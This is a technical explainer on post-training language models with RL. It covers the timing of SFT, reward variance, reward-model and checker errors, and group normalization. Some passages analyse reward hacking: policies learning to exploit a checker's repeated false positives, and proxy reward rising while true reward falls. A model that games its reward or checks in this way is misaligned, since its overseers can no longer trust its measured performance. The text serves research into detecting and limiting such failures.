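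The sampled estimate approaches the exact gradient as the number of responses grows, so drawing more responses would not have fixed the problem for these examples.

The researchers also derived training times for a simplified version of this setup, a linear model in which the examples don't affect one another. As the initial variance shrinks, the time for reinforcement learning grows in proportion to 1/variance, while the time for SFT grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose there are ten labels and the wrong ones start out equally likely. If the correct label starts with a probability of 1 in 100, their formulas imply that reinforcement learning takes about 19 times as long as SFT to make it the most likely label. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, reinforcement learning takes about 700 times as long.

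### Three common remedies fail

Back on NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues tried three standard adjustments to reinforcement learning, each at three settings, and compared them with running SFT first.

| Change | Training reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus with coefficient 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
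| SFT first, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

All nine adjusted runs ended with a lower reward than the unadjusted one. On ToTTo and CommonGen, no adjustment beat the default settings either. Running SFT first raised the training reward from the default 0.095 to 0.342 on ToTTo and from 0.164 to 0.265 on CommonGen.

A higher learning rate doesn't raise the low-variance prompts' share of the update, and it may make the updates from the other prompts too large for stable training. On ToTTo, a learning rate 100 times the default drove the reward to zero.

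Raising the temperature makes responses more varied, but it can shift most of the probability to tokens that make no sense. Temperature divides the logits by a constant before softmax, and a constant above 1 flattens the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a sensible next token probability 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 10,000 others. At temperature 2, the sensible token's probability falls to about 3 percent. Nearly all the responses are then gibberish and score about equally badly.

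An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability widely. It creates a gradient on a low-variance prompt, but that gradient doesn't depend on which responses are good. When there are only a few possible actions, the best one soon gets some of the probability, but a language model has so many possible responses that the bonus mostly makes bad ones more likely.

The tests covered only one adjustment at a time, with three values of each, and Razin and colleagues note that their search for remedies was not exhaustive. More targeted ways of increasing variety might still work.

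### A small amount of SFT goes a long way

On NarrativeQA, the jump from 0.101 to 0.537 overstates how much SFT helped the reinforcement learning that followed. SFT alone reached 0.493, so most of the gain came directly from SFT.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that limited SFT to 1 percent of the labeled prompts and 40 percent of the training steps. The resulting model had a noticeably lower reward than the fully trained SFT model, but after reinforcement learning it reached 96 percent of the reward achieved with full SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The short SFT phase also considerably reduced the number of prompts with near-zero reward standard deviation.

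This fits the theory well. SFT only has to make decent answers common enough that some sampled responses score higher than others, and reinforcement learning can then teach the model to answer well. However, these experiments used small models and no reward model trained on human preferences, and they don't show how long SFT should go on.

### Too much SFT can undo the benefit

SFT keeps raising the probability of the supplied responses as long as training continues. Long SFT can therefore make a model nearly deterministic, which Razin and colleagues thought unlikely, and the model's reward variance then falls toward zero again.

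Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on math problems, first with SFT and then with GRPO. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after SFT rose for up to four epochs (passes over the data), but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterward.

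Aphale and Liu (2026) trace such a failure step by step in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved it at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and a reward for passing all the tests. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

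They measured pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten is. They also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
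| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The version with the best pass@1 after SFT became the worst after reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu explain this by groups of responses that all receive the same reward and so provide no gradient. If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of eight provides no gradient with probability

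$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

This share exceeds one half when $p$ is below 0.083. The 5.8-epoch model started at 0.187, where the formula gives about 19 percent of groups without a gradient. In the seed examined in detail, its pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200, where the formula gives 85 percent. These percentages are estimates from an average success rate on test problems, and the true share is higher when some problems are harder than others.

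The groups without a gradient therefore appeared mostly during reinforcement learning. By the formula, the over-trained model starts with fewer of them, since the 1-epoch model's pass@1 of 0.151 implies about 27 percent. Choosing the model with the higher reward variance just before reinforcement learning would have meant choosing the wrong one. The over-trained model was at a disadvantage because its entropy started lower and then fell faster, by 78 percent between steps 10 and 400, compared with 37 percent for the 1-epoch model.

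Missing gradients are also a better explanation for the model's failure to recover than for its initial decline, because a policy should stay roughly where it is without a gradient. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay degraded the model further. But pass@1 had already more than halved by step 50, when about half of the groups still had a gradient by their formula, so something else probably started the decline.

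The size of the effect also depends on the measurement. The peaks in the table come from 20 responses per problem. With 128 responses per problem after training, pass@10 was 0.597 for the 1-epoch model, 0.643 for the 1.9-epoch model and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch model. The over-trained model was still the worst, but by a much smaller margin, and the best amount of SFT was about two epochs. By this measure, reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 for all five models.

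A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, didn't collapse. Its pass@1 before reinforcement learning was between 0.351 and 0.413, which implies that at most about 3 percent of groups lacked a gradient. All four versions that the researchers trained improved slightly, including the one with 5.8 epochs of SFT.

Aphale and Liu tried two repairs on the 5.8-epoch Qwen model, with one seed and one setting each. A KL penalty reduced its peak pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in the vocabulary, raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning to 0.600 but cut the later peak to 0.214. Like a high temperature, label smoothing adds variety whether or not the added responses make sense.

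Over-training can also limit the gains from reinforcement learning without making gradients vanish. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on a 4-billion-parameter model. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and reduced the later gains from reinforcement learning. Yet the over-trained model had larger gradient norms throughout reinforcement learning, while its parameters moved less.

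The variance bound allows this because it also includes a factor for how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and that factor may have grown with the model's weights. Adam could explain the small movement, since it turns large but erratic gradients into small net steps. Monitoring only the gradient norm would have missed the problem. Liu and colleagues repaired over-trained models by averaging their weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions.

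### How long to run SFT

Doing SFT first is still good advice for a model that rarely produces a good response, but stopping SFT as early as possible is not a safe rule. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, a 2025 study of reasoning skills, reinforcement learning became much more effective once SFT had run for about 2,000 steps, and further SFT did no harm. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed during reinforcement learning after 1 or 16 epochs of SFT, but not after 8. The paper links the collapse after 16 epochs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed in training and in sampling, which is a different problem from low reward variance.

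Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, make the strongest case for long SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 different examples. SFT alone averaged 76.9 on math benchmarks, above their estimated ceiling of 74.3 for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score further. They recommend switching to reinforcement learning once the loss on held-out examples has leveled off or begun to rise slightly.

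The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Aphale and Liu repeated 5,000 examples almost six times, and Liu and colleagues made 32 passes over their data. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of different solutions has far less opportunity to memorize particular responses, so the number of repetitions may matter more than the total amount of SFT. Another option is to change the loss, as *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) does to encourage diversity selectively during SFT. It reports average gains of 2.06 and 1.20 points after reinforcement learning on two models.

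Pass@1 is a poor guide to when to stop supervised training, because it doesn't show whether rewards vary within each prompt. Suppose one model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, while another solves every prompt half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With groups of eight samples, the first model gives reinforcement learning no gradient on any prompt, while the second gives it a gradient on more than 99 percent of them. Pass@64 is 50 percent for the first model and nearly 100 percent for the second. Across versions of Llama3-8B with different amounts of SFT, Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the score after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.75 for pass@1. Held-out loss did almost as well, at 0.94.

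The Qwen failure could not have been predicted even from pass@64, which was between 0.897 and 0.932 for all five versions before reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu therefore propose monitoring entropy during the run and stopping if it has fallen by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 would save 62.5 percent of the computation in their 400-step runs, although they set the cutoff using a single model.

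## Which reward errors slow training, which do not matter and which help

High reward variance allows a large policy gradient, but that gradient may push the policy toward worse responses. In the five-response example, a third reward model, R, could give D a score of 1 and every other response a score of 0, although D is the worst of the four common responses. R's reward variance is 0.16, higher than Q's 0.116, so a developer who went by variance alone would choose R.

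For a tabular policy, we can compute what each reward model does to the ground truth reward. Expected ground truth reward changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient and the gradient that training follows:

$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm{G}}}{dt} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)^2\, A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)\, A_{\mathrm{G}}(y)$$

On the first step, the ground truth reward falls by $0.019\,\eta$ under R, whereas it rose under Q. Lower variance slows this harm, just as it slows the benefit from a good reward model. If R's top score is reduced from 1 to 0.1, the ranking stays the same, the variance drops to 0.0016, and the ground truth reward falls one tenth as fast. The policy still goes through the same changes until it almost always answers D, but it takes ten times as long.

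### Which responses gain probability

Whether a particular wrong score matters depends on which responses training makes more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for a single prompt with a finite list of responses, using exact gradients and gradient flow (the limit of very small steps). Each response has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. The logit then changes at the rate

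$$\pi_\theta(y)\,A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi_\theta(z)\,A_{\mathrm{RM}}(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

The first term is the response's own contribution, and the sum is the influence of other responses whose features overlap with its features. If the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the sum is zero and the policy behaves like a tabular one.

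When a response scores below the policy's average reward, its own contribution to the gradient lowers its logit. The average never falls under gradient flow, so the response stays below it. Suppose the average is 0 and a reward model gives a bad response −0.3 instead of the correct −0.9. The response generally loses probability either way, so the error is harmless. An error does matter if it puts the best response below average, because training then can't promote that response.

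A wrong score also does little harm if the policy rarely gives the response, because the probability multiplies the advantage. Shang and colleagues prove this for two reward functions that differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of rare responses. Let $B$ be the length of the longest feature vector. If the rare responses have a total starting probability of at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

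then the two trained policies stay within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ until time $T$. The guarantee weakens very quickly with training time. For $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at $T = 1$ and about $4 \times 10^{-46}$ at $T = 10$. The proof is surely pessimistic, but a rare response with the highest score can take over eventually, so its error is harmless only for a limited time.

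### A mediocre response can trap the policy

Some errors speed up training. This example uses three responses with ground truth rewards of 1 (best), 0.8 (mediocre) and −1 (bad), the values in Shang and colleagues' simulations. A tabular policy initially gives the best response with probability 0.01 and the other two with probability 0.495 each. One copy of the policy trains on the ground truth, and another trains on an altered reward that gives the mediocre response −1 instead of 0.8. Time in the table is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so with a step size of 0.1, time 41 is 410 steps.

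| Time | Best response, trained on ground truth | Mediocre response, trained on ground truth | Ground truth reward, trained on ground truth | Best response, trained on altered reward | Ground truth reward, trained on altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.495 | −0.09 | 0.010 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.963 | 0.74 | 0.014 | −0.08 |
| 41 | 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4,500 | 0.0003 | 0.9996 | 0.80 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
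| 17,300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99998 | 1.00 |

The copy trained on the correct reward takes more than 400 times as long to reach an average of 0.9. The best response starts with the larger advantage, 1.09 against 0.89 for the mediocre one. But the mediocre response is about 50 times as common, so its logit grows about 40 times as fast. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and the best response becomes rarer than it was at the start. By time 4,500, if an algorithm sampled responses in groups of eight, only about one group in 400 would contain the best one.

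Before training, the reward variance is 0.81 under the ground truth and 0.04 under the altered reward, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would be a mistake here. Shang and colleagues point out that learning from the ground truth is slow because its variance collapses during training. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.90 to about 0.016 as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

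The copy trained with the altered reward has the lower ground truth reward until about time 38, so a developer who stopped at time 30 would have been better off with the correct scores.

The gap is wider when the best response starts out rarer. If its starting probability is 0.001, the copy trained on the altered reward needs about 340 units of time and the copy trained on the ground truth needs about 1.9 million. Shang and colleagues prove a general version under stricter conditions on the starting policy. If the best response starts with probability $p$, training on the ground truth takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the altered reward takes at most a constant times $p^{-1}$. The difference therefore grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero.

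The effect of rewarding a mediocre response also depends on how its features relate to those of the best response. If they overlap, making one response more likely also makes the other more likely, so the policy is stuck on the mediocre one for less time. With enough overlap, scoring the mediocre response low can even keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. If the features point in opposing directions, the policy is stuck for longer, and from some starting points it never escapes. Partial credit may therefore help with a nearly complete proof, which probably has much in common with a complete one. It is less likely to help with an evasive answer, which probably shares much less with a good one.

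Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formal constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

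The starting probabilities don't fully explain which reward works better. In some of Shang and colleagues' runs with very unequal constraints, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. They also cite work on models that hardly ever give a fully correct response, in which starting with partial credit and switching later helped.

### Scores that are too high

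Suppose the response scored 0.8 is really as bad as the third, with a ground truth reward of −1. The reward model still gives the best response the top score, and the policy's probabilities change exactly as in the left half of the table. By time 4,500, the proxy reward has risen from −0.09 to 0.80, while the ground truth reward has fallen from −0.98 to −0.999. The policy finds the best response after about time 17,000, but few developers would wait that long, and until then the run is indistinguishable from reward hacking.

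If the reward model scores the bad response above the best one, waiting doesn't help, because the policy that maximizes the proxy reward is itself a bad policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. The proxy reward kept rising, but the ground truth reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in ground truth reward with

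$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Beyond that point, further optimization does damage.

Their curve is plotted against distance from the starting policy, not training time. A reward model with larger score differences moves the policy over that distance faster. If the extra variance comes from overrated responses, the policy reaches the peak sooner and has more training left in which to decline. A KL penalty or a bounded transformation of the scores can limit this, but neither corrects the ranking of responses.

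### An accuracy measure that forgives harmless errors

Standard accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy* (HAcc), which forgives errors that are unlikely to attract the policy. Each test example has one preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y_k^-$. The reward model gets the example right if

$$\max_k\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{ r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^+),\; \bar V_{\mathrm{RM}}(x) \big\}$$

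where $\bar V_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$ is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. Standard accuracy requires the preferred response to outscore all the rejected ones. HAcc also accepts the example if every rejected response scores below the policy's average.

HAcc was tested on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Each was trained with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using 13 reward models and three runs per combination, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. Across reward models, HAcc usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in ground truth reward than standard accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the best HAcc also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing the one with the best standard accuracy. The pattern was similar with other prompts, another ground truth model, and a GPT model as judge.

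The improvement is real but small. Correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy is likely to produce didn't help consistently. All the measures predicted much better on examples from the training prompts than on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

The five-response example suggests why HAcc falls short. Reward model P still gets all 10 pairs right, although it trains the policy slowly. Q and R get similar scores, with 8 and 7 pairs right, although Q improves the policy and R ruins it. A reward model that scored every benchmark response below the policy's average would also get a perfect HAcc, however it ranked the responses.

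### Random errors in a checker

Verifiable rewards contain errors too. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ (the false positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability $b$ (the false negative rate). A correct response then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the expected gap shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

If the policy is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is $a + Jp$, where $a$ is the average reward for an incorrect response and $J$ is the average reward for a correct response minus $a$. The gradient is then $J\,\nabla p$. Random errors therefore multiply the expected gradient by $J$ without changing its direction, as long as $J$ is positive and the error rates are the same for every response.

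Checker errors can raise the measured reward variance while shrinking the expected gradient. For a policy that is correct once in 100 attempts, a perfect checker gives a variance of 0.0099. If the checker instead accepts 20 percent of wrong responses ($a = 0.2$) and rejects 10 percent of correct ones ($b = 0.1$), the variance rises to 0.164, about 17 times as large, but the expected gradient is 30 percent smaller. Only about 3 percent of that variance comes from the difference between correct and wrong responses.

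Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the analysis to GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their model, the policy moves toward correct responses when $J$ is positive, toward wrong ones when it is negative, and in no preferred direction when it is zero. They tested this by adding random errors to the test results for Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 prompts for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

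| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Training makes the model worse when $J$ is below zero, and a $J$ of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues calculate that a KL penalty would stop such a collapse partway, but would still leave the model worse than it started.

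The evidence that positive $J$ affects only the speed of learning is weaker. In theory, every run with positive $J$ reaches the same final result, but the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

They estimate that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the training needed, but by their formula the slowdown depends heavily on how often the policy is already correct. At a success rate of 50 percent, learning runs at a little over half the normal speed, whether the errors are all false positives or all false negatives. At a success rate of 1 percent, it runs at about 70 percent of normal speed if the errors are all false negatives, but only 10 percent if they are all false positives. This is because frequent false positives raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the advantage of the rare correct response.

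This probably explains why the two settings with $J = 0.3$ gave different results. At a success rate of 12.8 percent, the formula predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with false negatives as with false positives. Rad and colleagues instead cite their end-of-training result, which favors a checker without false negatives and so predicts the opposite.

How the errors are distributed also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. Inverting a group with probability $q$ multiplies its expected advantages by $1-2q$. The score stayed within about 1 point of the noise-free 0.890 at rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent, then dropped substantially at 40 percent. Each setting had only three to six runs, so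 the true losses could be larger.

Inverting the results of 10 percent of individual responses did more harm than inverting the results of 10 percent of whole groups. The best scores were 0.864 and 0.891 respectively, though the first comes from only two runs. When all the results in a group of equally bad responses flip together, the responses stay tied and the group still provides no gradient. Independent errors can break the tie and produce a random gradient. For example, if eight responses are all wrong and each has a 10 percent chance of a false positive, at least one earns an undeserved reward 57 percent of the time.

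### Errors that the policy can learn to exploit

Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based math checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while language models used as judges tend to give wrong solutions too much credit. To correct for the rule-based checkers' errors, it uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers and estimates the false negative rate from the results.

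Repeated false positives are more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce them. Suppose a tabular policy gives a correct response with probability 0.05, a trick that always fools the checker with probability 0.10, and a plainly wrong response otherwise. The false positive rate is 0.10/0.95, or about 11 percent, so $J$ starts at 0.89, better than the 0.7 at which Qwen2.5-3B learned well. The correct response and the trick both earn 1, but the trick gains probability faster because it starts out more common.

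Under gradient flow, the share of correct responses rises to about 13 percent by the time the checker passes 70 percent of all responses. It then falls to about 4 percent as the pass rate reaches 99 percent, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. By then, nearly all the incorrect responses are the trick, and $J$ has dropped to about 0.01. A developer who measured the checker's error rates only before training would have had no warning of this decline.

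Evidence from language models supports this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while false positives that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger cause gradual or limited losses. The review rates this evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

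Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in a single training run, and the two differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from exploitable mistakes and how much from a higher error rate.

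## What rescaling and normalizing rewards can and cannot fix

Reward model P ranks all five responses correctly but trains the policy slowly, because its scores for the four common responses lie within 0.06 of one another. Multiplying all its scores by 19 keeps the ranking and raises the reward standard deviation from 0.018 to about 0.34, the same as Q's. If this is enough to fix the slow training, low reward variance seems to be only a matter of units. The rare response E then scores −19, which is outside the range of −1 to 1 that the published theorems assume, but nothing in practice enforces that range.

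The objection is mostly right for P on its own. It fails when some prompts have much lower reward variance than others, because multiplying all rewards by one constant doesn't change the ratios between those variances. It also fails when variance is low because good responses are rare.

### One constant for every reward

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies reward variance by $c^2$. With plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ and a KL coefficient $\lambda$, the update becomes

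$$\eta\,\nabla\big(c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big) = c\,\eta\,\nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as leaving them unchanged, multiplying the learning rate by $c$ and dividing the KL coefficient $\lambda$ by $c$. If a developer also multiplies $\lambda$ by $c$, only the effective learning rate changes. Under gradient flow, the policy then goes through exactly the same stages, $c$ times as fast.

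The change in the KL coefficient affects where training ends. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. With P's scores and $\lambda = 0.05$, that policy outputs A only 18 percent of the time, and its expected ground truth reward is 0.11. With the scores multiplied by 19 and the same $\lambda$, it outputs A more than 99 percent of the time, and its expected ground truth reward is almost 0.9. A KL penalty of ordinary size can therefore keep a policy trained with a low-variance reward model from improving much, however long training runs.

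Most developers use Adam, which cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ does little except weaken the KL penalty. The cancellation fails only when gradients are extremely small, because Adam adds a constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the gradient size it divides by. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the typical gradient entry is about $10^{-8}$ when the whole gradient has a norm of about 0.0005.

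Gradient clipping also limits the effect of a large scaling factor $c$. If a batch's gradient norm exceeds a fixed limit, clipping scales the gradient down to that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and two batches have gradient norms of 0.12 and 0.008. Multiplying the rewards by 100 raises the norms to 12 and 0.8, and clipping reduces the first to 1. Clipping can therefore shrink the difference between batches, but it can't rebalance the prompts within a batch because it scales all their gradients by the same factor.

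### Signal and noise grow together

Razin and colleagues call scaling rewards a naive solution. They argue that when reward variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from samples, and scaling the rewards will amplify that noise.

Scaling the rewards amplifies the gradient and its noise by the same factor. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) defines the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the squared norm of the true gradient divided by the total variance of an estimate from a single response. Multiplying the rewards and $\lambda$ by $c$ multiplies both the squared norm and the variance by $c^2$, so the SNR doesn't change.

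Their analysis also gives a learning rate. For a batch of $N$ prompts, the rate that minimizes their upper bound on the final loss is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}}{1 + N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. Scaling the rewards multiplies $L$ by $c$ and doesn't affect the SNR, so the best learning rate falls by a factor of $c$ and the resulting step is the same as before. The amplified noise is a real problem only for someone who scales the rewards and forgets to retune the learning rate.

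Low variance also doesn't imply a noisy gradient. In the five-response example, with the exact average score as the baseline, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is 0.26 for P and 0.14 for Q, even though P's gradient is smaller.

The argument about noise is stronger when a good response is rare. Take a policy with one adjustable logit, which earns 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The SNR is then approximately $p$. At $p = 0.01$, an algorithm needs about 100 responses to the prompt before the signal is as large as the noise. Multiplying the rewards by a constant does not make the good response more frequent. Sampling more responses does help, which is why Razin and colleagues suggest combining it with more sophisticated scaling. Huang and colleagues show that this helps only up to a point when a batch contains only some of the training prompts, because the choice of prompts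 also adds noise, which only more prompts can reduce.

### What the published variances measure

Razin and colleagues generally saw the training reward rise more with higher-variance reward models, and in preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change the main trends. Their training code used Adam, which would cancel most of the scaling whether or not noise was a problem, so we can learn little about noise from this result.

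To put their reward models on the same scale, they sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores from every reward and divided the result by the scores' standard deviation. After this step, the total variance of the scores is 1. Part of that variance is between responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores on average than others.

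The reported reward variances are therefore approximately shares of the total. For the reward model trained on the policy's own responses, 63 percent of the variance was between responses to the same prompt. For the one trained only on UltraFeedback, the share was 31 percent. The rest of its variance came mostly from differences between easy and hard prompts, or between popular and unpopular topics, which don't affect the policy gradient. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change these shares, so the scale of the scores doesn't explain the difference between the two reward models.

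To build the artificial reward model with perfect accuracy, the researchers multiplied the ground truth scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts and left the other half unchanged. If they had done this on all the prompts, their normalization would have restored the ground truth reward exactly. The ground truth reward rose slowly when they trained a policy with this reward model. That is good evidence that training slows when variance is uneven and half the prompts contribute almost nothing to the update, but not that uniformly compressed scores would slow training after normalization. They report similar trends with other percentages of prompts and other shrinking factors.

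They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with each of six reward models, once dividing rewards by the standard deviation of all the scores and once by the square root of the average reward variance within prompts. The second divisor gives all the reward models the same average variance at the start. With it, the original variance had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in the reward used for training, but only 0.28 with the rise in ground truth reward, down from 0.41 with the first divisor. Both divisors are constants, so with Adam the two experiments should differ little except in the strength of the KL penalty. With so few reward models, correlations of 0.28 and 0.41 are both weak evidence.

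### Dividing by the batch or by the group

Normalization schemes differ most in what they divide by. A statistic from a fixed dataset, like the one above, is constant for the whole run. A batch or running statistic changes during training. It shrinks as scores converge, which raises the effective learning rate, but at any one step it is the same for every prompt. Group standardization, as in GRPO, divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in that prompt's group of responses.

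The table gives the gradient norm for each prompt in the earlier batch, where one prompt has scores like P's and the other has scores like Q's. It assumes the groups are large enough to estimate each standard deviation well.

| Divisor | Prompt with P's scores | Prompt with Q's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of the advantages in the batch (0.24) | 0.033 | 0.51 |
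| Standard deviation of the prompt's own group | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch enlarges the gradients of a low-variance prompt and a high-variance prompt by the same factor, so the low-variance prompt still contributes too little to the update. To correct this imbalance, each prompt's rewards must be divided by the standard deviation of its own group of responses.

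### Group standardization puts P ahead of Q

Without normalization, the ground truth reward rose by $0.0014\,\eta$ on the first step under P and by $0.0074\,\eta$ under Q. Dividing each increase by that reward model's standard deviation gives $0.075\,\eta$ for P and $0.022\,\eta$ for Q. P now raises the ground truth reward more than three times as fast as Q, and slightly faster than training on the ground truth reward, which gives $0.072\,\eta$ after the same division.

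This limits the claim that an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if its reward variance is low. Dividing the advantages by $\mathrm{STD}(x)$ cancels the standard deviation in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound. The bound becomes $\sqrt{L}\,\gamma$, where $L$ is again the response length, so low variance no longer forces the update to be small. The claim still applies to RLOO and other methods that don't standardize each group, but it applies to GRPO only where the standardization fails.

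Dividing by the standard deviation has two side effects. The first is a weaker KL penalty on low-variance prompts. GRPO doesn't divide the KL term, so in the reward model's original units the KL coefficient on a prompt becomes $\lambda \cdot \mathrm{STD}(x)$. For P, a coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.0009, and the policy can drift much further on such prompts. The second is that bad reward models do harm faster. Without standardization, reward model R, which scores the worst common response highest, lowered the ground truth reward ten times more slowly when its top score was 0.1 instead of 1. With standardization, both versions lower it by $0.048\,\eta$ on the first step.

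### Small groups and close scores

With few responses per prompt, group standardization discards information. In a group of two, the better-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however far apart their scores are. This is a serious problem for Q, because only A's large lead made up for Q's wrong order of B, C and D. With groups of two, the first step under Q lowers the ground truth reward by $0.020\,\eta$ on average, while the first step under P still raises it by $0.042\,\eta$.

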